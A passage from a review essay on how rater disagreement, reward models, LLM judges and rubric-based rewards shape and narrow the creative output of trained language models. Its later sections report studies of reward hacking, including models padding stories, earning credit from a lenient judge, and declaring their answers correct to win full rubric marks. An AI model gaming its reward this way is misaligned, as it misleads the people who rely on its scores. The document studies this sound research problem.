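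### Removing the comparisons that divide raters

Jin and colleagues took the opposite approach to disagreement. They built a test for reward models in which each item contains a request, two answers and a criterion for comparing them. One criterion is whether the first stanza of a poem vividly describes the cats in a picture. Three doctoral students in computer science, all co-authors, wrote the criteria and then independently chose the better answer or called a tie.

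The team discarded 23 per cent of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15 per cent because the three raters reached no consensus. That left 3,725 comparisons. Both percentages are of the original pool, so the raters failed to reach consensus on about one in five of the samples with a usable criterion. The team reports a Krippendorff's alpha of .701.

Removing items can raise agreement without changing anyone's judgement. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons without ties, three raters all agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. If each answer wins about half the time, Krippendorff's alpha is about .73. Deleting the 20 split comparisons raises it to 1.

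There is a good case for removing some items, because nobody can mark a test question that has no agreed answer, and some disagreements between raters who have a written criterion will be mistakes. Jin and colleagues also argue that explicit criteria reduce the influence of a rater's culture or personal taste. This is convincing for a criterion such as whether an answer avoids suggesting anything illegal, but less so for whether it describes cats vividly, where three students in the same field may agree partly because they have similar tastes.

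Because comparisons that divided the raters were removed, the benchmark cannot show how a reward model scores them or whose opinions its scores match. On such a comparison, one model might give the two answers nearly equal scores while another strongly favours the longer one, yet both could do equally well on the comparisons that remain. Including ties does not solve this, because a tie means that the raters agreed the answers were equally good. Jin and colleagues' best model chose correctly in 73.7 per cent of the comparisons without ties, but how it would have scored the contested ones is unknown.

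A written criterion does not always override an LLM judge's usual preferences. The researchers asked models to choose first without a criterion and then with one. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was about 26 per cent lower when the criterion conflicted with its original choice than when the two matched, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about 18 per cent lower.

### Creative writing without obvious errors

Removing items can also make a test more valid. If one story has a good plot and another is full of grammatical mistakes, a reward model can pick the better story just by detecting the mistakes. Ying and colleagues tried to prevent this in WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. The texts range from poems and science fiction to advertisements and product manuals.

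Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request. An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request. Eleven raters then trained for eight hours, partly by discussing disagreements over 50 examples, and scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three raters favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length or other confounding features.

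Requiring at least two of the three raters to favour the same text is a weaker test than it seems, because two will always agree if none calls a tie, even if all three choose at random. The required gap in scores does more to exclude doubtful pairs. Both rules allow one rater to dissent, so a single trained person would probably not match every label either. Without a figure for how often people match the labels, it is hard to say how far the models fall short of human raters.

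| Type of model | Number of models | Average accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that give only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The 81.8 per cent that Ying and colleagues report for the models that reason first is one model's score in English, and the average for all three in both languages is much lower. Writing out reasoning did not guarantee a high score. One of the three averaged only about 54 per cent, and LLM judges designed to reason did no better than the others. Two of the score-only models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one set out would raise the group's average only to 53.5 per cent.

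The researchers contrast these results with the 95 per cent accuracy that reward models reach on RewardBench, an older test that includes factual errors and unsafe answers. They conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. This is plausible, but the two tests also use different texts and raters. A stronger experiment would test the same pairs twice, once unchanged and once with errors added to the less creative text.

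The preferred and rejected texts still differ in length, despite the attempt to match them. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. Favouring longer texts could still have helped a reward model, so length matching alone does not explain the score-only models' poor results. The difference in length may also have helped the model that scored 81.8 per cent.

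Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varied between genres. One model was right on 18.2 per cent of the Chinese poetry pairs, and another on 81.8 per cent. Nearly all the scores for this genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that it contains only about 11 pairs. With so few pairs, about one in 15 models guessing at random would score that low or that high. The benchmark is large enough to compare models overall, but not to show that a model understands fiction and fails at poetry.

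The raters' rubric also reflects a particular taste. The top score is for original, engaging work of publishable quality, while a text gets a 1 for following a rigid template or using words such as "quantum" outside science. Many readers would share these dislikes, but the training may have taught the raters to agree on them. Ying and colleagues did not compare the raters' scores with those of untrained readers.

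### Business ideas and individual experts

Experts can use the same rubric and still disagree. Hirota and colleagues collected 3,109 scores for 307 product ideas that language models generated from patents. The ideas came from language technology, computer science and materials chemistry, and every expert had at least five years' experience in the field. Technical experts judged feasibility, innovativeness and competitive advantage, while business experts judged customers' needs and market size. Both groups judged how specific each idea was. Experts did not score an idea's other qualities if it was too vague, and technical experts also skipped innovativeness and competitive advantage if it looked unworkable.

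The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for two of the fields. The last two columns show how well LLM judges, described below, picked out the half of the ideas that an expert had scored highest. Choosing at random would find about 50 per cent of them.

| Quality | Expert agreement, language technology | Expert agreement, materials chemistry | Pooled judge | Judge fitted to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
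| Specificity | .06 | .04 | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | −.03 | −.28 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | .33 | .46 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −.08 | −.02 | 66% | 64% |
| Customers' need | −.23 | .05 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | .48 | .08 | 49% | 67% |

Most of the agreement figures are close to zero, and two are clearly negative. Agreement is higher, but still modest, for innovativeness, the quality closest to creativity. The rubric may be one reason it is not higher. A score of 3 is for "a use case I hadn't thought of, but not particularly exciting", so two experts who have already thought of different use cases can both follow the rubric correctly and give different scores.

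If most of the ideas were about equally specific, some of the low figures may also reflect that lack of variety, as with the 20 dull uses for a brick.

Hirota and colleagues report better agreement about which ideas were strong. For each pair of experts, they listed the ideas each expert had scored above their own median, then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on either list. The Jaccard similarity, as this measure is called, ignores whether one expert scores more generously than another, which is useful when a company only needs a shortlist. But two people who each choose half the ideas at random will get about .33, whereas Krippendorff's alpha is 0 at chance level, so a higher Jaccard figure is not enough to show better agreement. The researchers would need to subtract the overlap expected by chance.

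The researchers next tested whether an LLM judge should imitate a panel or a particular expert. All the judges received the rubric. The pooled judge also received up to nine scores from other experts, while the fitted judge received up to nine that the target expert had given to ideas based on other patents. The researchers compared each judge's scores with the target expert's. Across four versions of the language model Qwen3, the fitted judge usually matched the expert more closely. With GPT-5 mini, fitting raised Krippendorff's alpha from .19 to .40 for customers' need and from .05 to .26 for market size.

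This is good evidence that some of the disagreement came from personal standards. If it had all been random error, an expert's earlier scores would have helped the judge no more than anyone else's.

The fitted judge may have learned, in part, to score more severely. In one example, an expert gave an idea for customising medical records software a 2 for innovativeness. The fitted judge also gave it a 2, while the pooled judge gave it a 4. Both judges described the idea as a plausible extension of the patent, so they differed mainly in how generously they scored it. The shortlist results in the table are more informative because severity does not affect them. On the shortlists, the fitted judge did better on four of the six qualities, with large gains for technical validity and market size.

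For innovativeness, the pooled judge was better at finding an expert's favourites than a judge fitted to that expert, though with GPT-5 mini the two were equally good. This may be because the experts share more of a standard for innovativeness than for most of the other qualities, which would make examples from colleagues useful. Competitive advantage does not fit this explanation, because the experts did not agree about it and the pooled judge still did slightly better. The results therefore do not support fitting a separate judge to every expert as a general rule for creativity.

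A fitted judge is useful for predicting what a particular reviewer would think, but it does not show which reviewer is right. A company that can fund only one product still has to choose which reviewer to follow. To find out whose standard is better, researchers would need to know which products succeeded.

### Whether people have a preference to report

Fitting a judge to one person makes sense only if that person has stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine responses. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random between interviews.

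Ghafouri and colleagues separate four things that a rating might reflect. A person may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. A person may also make up a preference on the spot, using whatever the wording brings to mind. The measurement may be faulty, for example when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Or people may understand the question in the same way and really prefer different answers. The researchers recommend giving less weight to the first kind of response, improving the questions for the second and third, and preserving differences only in the fourth.

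To see how often ratings were unstable, they searched two existing datasets for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

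In 44 of the PRISM cases, the request, answer and model were identical. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as an absence of preference, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, 4 as measurement faults and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. These figures do not show how common each kind is in the whole dataset, because the researchers had selected cases where the scores differed. The classification also depends on their reading of the content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but a rater who had just seen better or worse answers might have scored the same greeting differently.

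PluriHarms compared ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. Among 281 pairs of ratings, 17 per cent differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and a 0 to another version of it. These results come from only three pairs of requests, and the researchers decided which requests were equivalent. The version rated 0 mentioned maximising power output, which a rater might have taken for a legitimate aim.

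Inconsistent raters also judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average. In small panels, removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But the scale itself could produce some of this pattern. A person who gives every request 100 will never be inconsistent, whereas someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Filtering by consistency could therefore select the strictest raters instead of the most thoughtful ones. The researchers say they do not know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

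Their tests also cannot detect one of the four problems, that raters interpret "creative" differently. A rater who always takes the word to mean surprising will answer consistently when the question is repeated, and so will one who always takes it to mean clever and workable. To detect the difference, researchers would have to ask the raters what they meant or look for patterns in each rater's scores.

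These data concern values and harm, so they do not show how often people lack stable preferences about creativity. Repeated ratings of creativity would need particular care because surprise can wear off. Someone who gives the dance floor for snails a 5 on first reading and a 3 a week later may have had a real preference both times, and rated it lower because the idea was no longer new to them.

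## Experiments in training models on human feedback

When a panel's ratings are averaged, an idea that 40 per cent of raters preferred still gets a respectable score. But a language model trained on such ratings learns to produce whatever scores highest, so a small lead in score can become a large difference in what it writes.

### From a mild majority to near-uniform output

Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which grinds the brick into pigment, to answer B, the dance floor for snails. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap between A's score and B's gives:

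reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The disagreement has survived so far, because a gap of 0.41 still records a 60–40 split. Developers then usually train the language model to maximise:

average reward − β × departure from the original model

The departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers:

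new odds of A = original odds of A × e^(reward gap / β)

If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time. The table shows this percentage for other majorities and penalties.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

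These figures assume that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices, that the reward model has learned the exact split, and that training reaches the optimum. Developers who stop training early would keep more of the variety.

The least realistic assumption is that A and B start out equally probable. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of answers from two models and found that one answer was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because longer texts are less probable. If the original model gives A once in 1,000 answers and B the rest of the time, the same training raises A's share to only about 5 per cent, although most raters prefer A.

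Xiao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the penalty, since the model's output matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to give each answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The example partly supports both accounts. Without a penalty, the model would always give A, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it. But the penalty ties the result to the original model's tendencies.

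With more than two answers, a single score can also hide what people like most. Suppose 40 per cent of raters rank the snails first, then the pigment, then propping a door open. Another 35 per cent rank the pigment first, then the door, then the snails, and the remaining 25 per cent rank the door first, then the pigment, then the snails. The pigment wins most of its comparisons, so it gets the highest reward. With a β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model would suggest almost nothing else, even though 65 per cent of raters had a different favourite. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a proof that pooling raters with different criteria produces this kind of ranking, known as a Borda count.

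### Preference for familiar text

Variety could shrink even where raters have no real preference between the ideas. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, and that training amplifies this. They tested the first claim on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had been rated equally correct, and used two language models that had not been trained on preferences to estimate how predictable each answer was.

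People tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. An answer's chance of being preferred was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in predictability between it and the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below. In four other datasets, one of which used preferences from GPT-4, the more predictable answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

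None of this evidence comes from creative work. The datasets mostly concern helpfulness and summaries, where predictable text may also be clearer, so raters could prefer it partly because it is better. The closest evidence comes from open-ended requests, where Jiang and colleagues found that people tended to give higher ratings to text that a language model assigned a higher probability.

To show how the preference would reduce variety, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as real quality plus α times the logarithm of the text's original probability. Among equally good answers, the optimum is then:

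new probability ∝ original probability^(1 + α / β)

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with the other. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would turn a 60–40 split between two equally good answers into a 94–6 split.

However, that calculation mixes two scales. The estimates of α use the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. If every answer were 100 tokens long, the equivalent α would be .0057 and the exponent 1.06, and the split would move only to 61–39. The data therefore support the direction of the effect, but not a large effect through this mechanism.

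Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. For poems, stories and jokes, this method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on an automatic measure of variety as asking for one at a time. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Five at once | Five at once, with probabilities |
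|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. People rated only variety. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM to rate quality, and its ratings showed some loss, mainly with smaller models.

A later test, in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), was less favourable. It used simple questions with many correct answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87 per cent of the possibilities if asked for answers with probabilities and 93 per cent if simply asked for all the answers. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

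### Where training loses variety

Preference data cannot explain all of the loss of variety, because much of it happens earlier. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Many then use direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models at each stage. It fell from 45.4 per cent in the original model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference training, so about 70 per cent of the loss came before the model was trained on any preferences.

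Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the same stages in Olmo 3, a family of models with published training data. They had each model write 16 stories per prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The number fell from 6.9 for the original model to about 2.6 for two fully trained versions. An LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original's in over 97 per cent of comparisons, though the original was easy to beat because it had never learned to follow requests. Other versions, trained without the supervised and preference stages, kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

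The training stage that reduced variety most depended on the data. Across 15 tasks, one version lost 62 per cent of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on examples from only two other models. Another version, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38 per cent at that stage and 23 per cent during preference training.

Whether training appears to reduce variety also depends on how variety is measured. In one trained model's stories, the variety of words rose from .23 to .80 while the variety of meanings fell from .54 to .20. A researcher who counted only different phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

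The loss may also be reversible. Skobelev and colleagues trained four models on people's answers to surveys and on human-written computer programs. With enough examples, the variety of the models' output moved towards the human level, whether it had started below or above it. The same might happen with stories, but that is an inference, and the training would require many different human stories for each prompt.

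### Rubrics as rewards

Some developers replace the overall preference with a rubric. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Rubrics make scores more consistent, because the judge answers several narrow questions instead of forming its own idea of quality. The scores are also easier to check, because a second judge can look for the exact criterion the first got wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places rubrics between mechanical checks, which are too rigid for open-ended work, and single overall scores, which are opaque and easy to exploit. But a criterion such as "the plot is original" still requires judgement.

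A fixed rubric can also stop being useful as training continues. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used one to train a small model to write stories. The reward kept rising, but the stories stopped improving relative to the original model's. When they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion rose steadily, while overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. LLMs judged these comparisons, but a model trained on the strict rule for brick answers would show the same pattern.

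Motwani and colleagues' own method introduces a new criterion every 100 steps, gives it half the total weight, and splits the rest among the older criteria. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, and a story's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins.

Three people with professional writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained model and one by the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story overall in 70.5 per cent of comparisons, for creativity in 66.5 per cent and for coherence in 61.5 per cent. They showed no detectable preference for longer stories. This is good evidence that training on a rubric can improve creative writing as judged by independent human readers.

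Any two of the three raters agreed on between 76.8 and 84.8 per cent of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on categories corrected for chance, was .548. It is much lower than the percentages because two people who each chose the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time at random would already agree on 58 per cent of pairs. All three raters agreed on 70.8 per cent of pairs, which left 29.2 per cent in dispute even though the trained model was the clear winner overall.

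The human comparisons do not show that introducing the criteria gradually was responsible, because nobody compared the new method's stories with stories produced with a fixed rubric. GPT-5.2 did judge different versions of the method, each against the original model.

| How the judge rewarded stories | All criteria from the start | Criteria introduced gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Scored each story alone | 57.5% | 55.7% |
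| Compared stories in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing pairs. Introducing criteria gradually added a further 4.3 points, but this could easily be chance, because each evaluation run used only 40 pairs of stories. Whether the trained model did better also depended on the measure. On another benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories in 59.2 per cent of comparisons but gave them a lower average rubric score than the original model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

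### Meeting the rubric without improving

A model can score higher on a rubric because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger LLMs check the results.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its mistakes became more common as training went on. The share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. A typical mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

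Using a stronger judge did not make up for the rubric's omissions. The checkers preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but LLMs judging without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Closer agreement between the judges on each criterion would not have revealed this, because the list of criteria was incomplete.

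The checkers were LLMs and the task was not creative, so these results do not show that people would find rubric-trained stories worse. Motwani and colleagues' human comparisons suggest the opposite. Rubric training also does not always encourage padding. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained to follow complex instructions raised its rubric score from .756 to .795 while its answers became a third shorter, though the study measured the improvement with the rubric itself.

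There is some evidence that models take shortcuts in creative writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds a penalty whenever it detects a new flaw during training. By step 25, it was penalising stories that ran well past 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues. It added a penalty at step 50 for sentimental endings that repeat the theme, and another at step 85 for societies invented as a metaphor for a single emotion. The longer stories resemble the elaborate answers that automatic scorers overrate, but the later flaws would be harder to anticipate in a fixed rubric.

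A rubric can also stop distinguishing between answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models gained credit by declaring that their answers were correct, and at one point in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2 per cent of requests. For those requests, as in the attenuation paradox, perfectly consistent scores gave no information about which answer was best.

One remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out random criteria during training so that the model cannot optimise for a fixed list. When Motwani and colleagues tried this on stories, the win rate against the original model rose from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent on one benchmark but fell from 61.1 to 55.4 per cent on another.

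Another approach is to learn the rubric from good writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that current LLM graders fail to recognise expert human writing, so training on their scores would encourage worse prose. It proposes searching for criteria that separate experts' text from a model's continuation of the same passage, then training the model until no such criteria can be found. This would catch clichés that nobody had thought to list, but it would also reward any harmless habit that distinguishes the experts from the model.

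### Rewards that keep disagreement

Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty in the training goal with a reward for spreading probability across answers, so that the best solution reproduces the raters' split. In the two-answer example, the model would then give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

The researchers tested a practical version of the method on general chatbot conversations. With a β of 1, a measure of the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The text became less predictable, with perplexity, a measure of how surprising each word is, rising from 4.82 to 5.64. Answers also became more than twice as long. Overall variety, measured by entropy, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so matching the split between particular answers did not make the model more varied in general. The researchers did not ask new raters whether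 the reward model had the split right.

A reward model could also predict the whole spread of ratings instead of one score. In the example at the start, the pigment got a 4 and a 5, and the snails got a 5 and a 2. Rewarding the average favours the pigment by 4.5 to 3.5, while rewarding the chance of a 5 makes them equal. Predicting the spread preserves information about disagreement between raters, but the developer still has to decide what to reward.

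### Rewards for variety

Other methods reward answers for differing from one another, whether or not raters disagree about them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including some that favour rare, high-quality answers and some that reward novelty and surprise directly. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on 100 open-ended requests, with 64 answers to each. Two, DGRPO and DARLING, train the model that writes the answers. The third, creative priming, leaves that model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for it on each request. Albalak and colleagues also tried adding a reward for moving away from the original model's answers.

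The last column of the table counts the distinct kinds of answer that were both good enough and different enough from the original model's.

| Training | Variety | Quality | Distinct creative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 90.5 | – |
| DGRPO | 26.0 | 87.5 | 6.0 |
| DGRPO, rewarded for moving away | 34.0 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 11.7 | 93.6 | 1.8 |
| DARLING, rewarded for moving away | 18.0 | 88.4 | 16.4 |
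| Creative priming | 31.2 | 88.2 | 16.1 |
| Creative priming, rewarded for moving away | 33.4 | 85.7 | 22.8 |

Rewarding variety usually increased it but lowered quality somewhat. Without the extra reward for moving away, quality fell by similar amounts with DGRPO (3.0 points) and creative priming (2.3 points). With that reward, it fell by 13.2 points with DGRPO and 4.8 with creative priming. Training DGRPO on 64 answers per request instead of 8 moved its output further from the original model's but lowered quality from 77.3 to 69.1.

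All of these figures come from software. An LLM judged quality, and variety was measured as semantic distance, which correlates only moderately with people's ratings of originality. Semantic distance can also increase without the ideas improving. When asked what a time traveller first notices, the original model described a city in flowing prose, the DGRPO model gave one terse line about neon and advertisements, and the DARLING model gave a long numbered analysis. Albalak and colleagues found the same styles across the other requests. Some of the measured difference from the original model may therefore be a change of format, which human raters comparing the ideas could have discounted.
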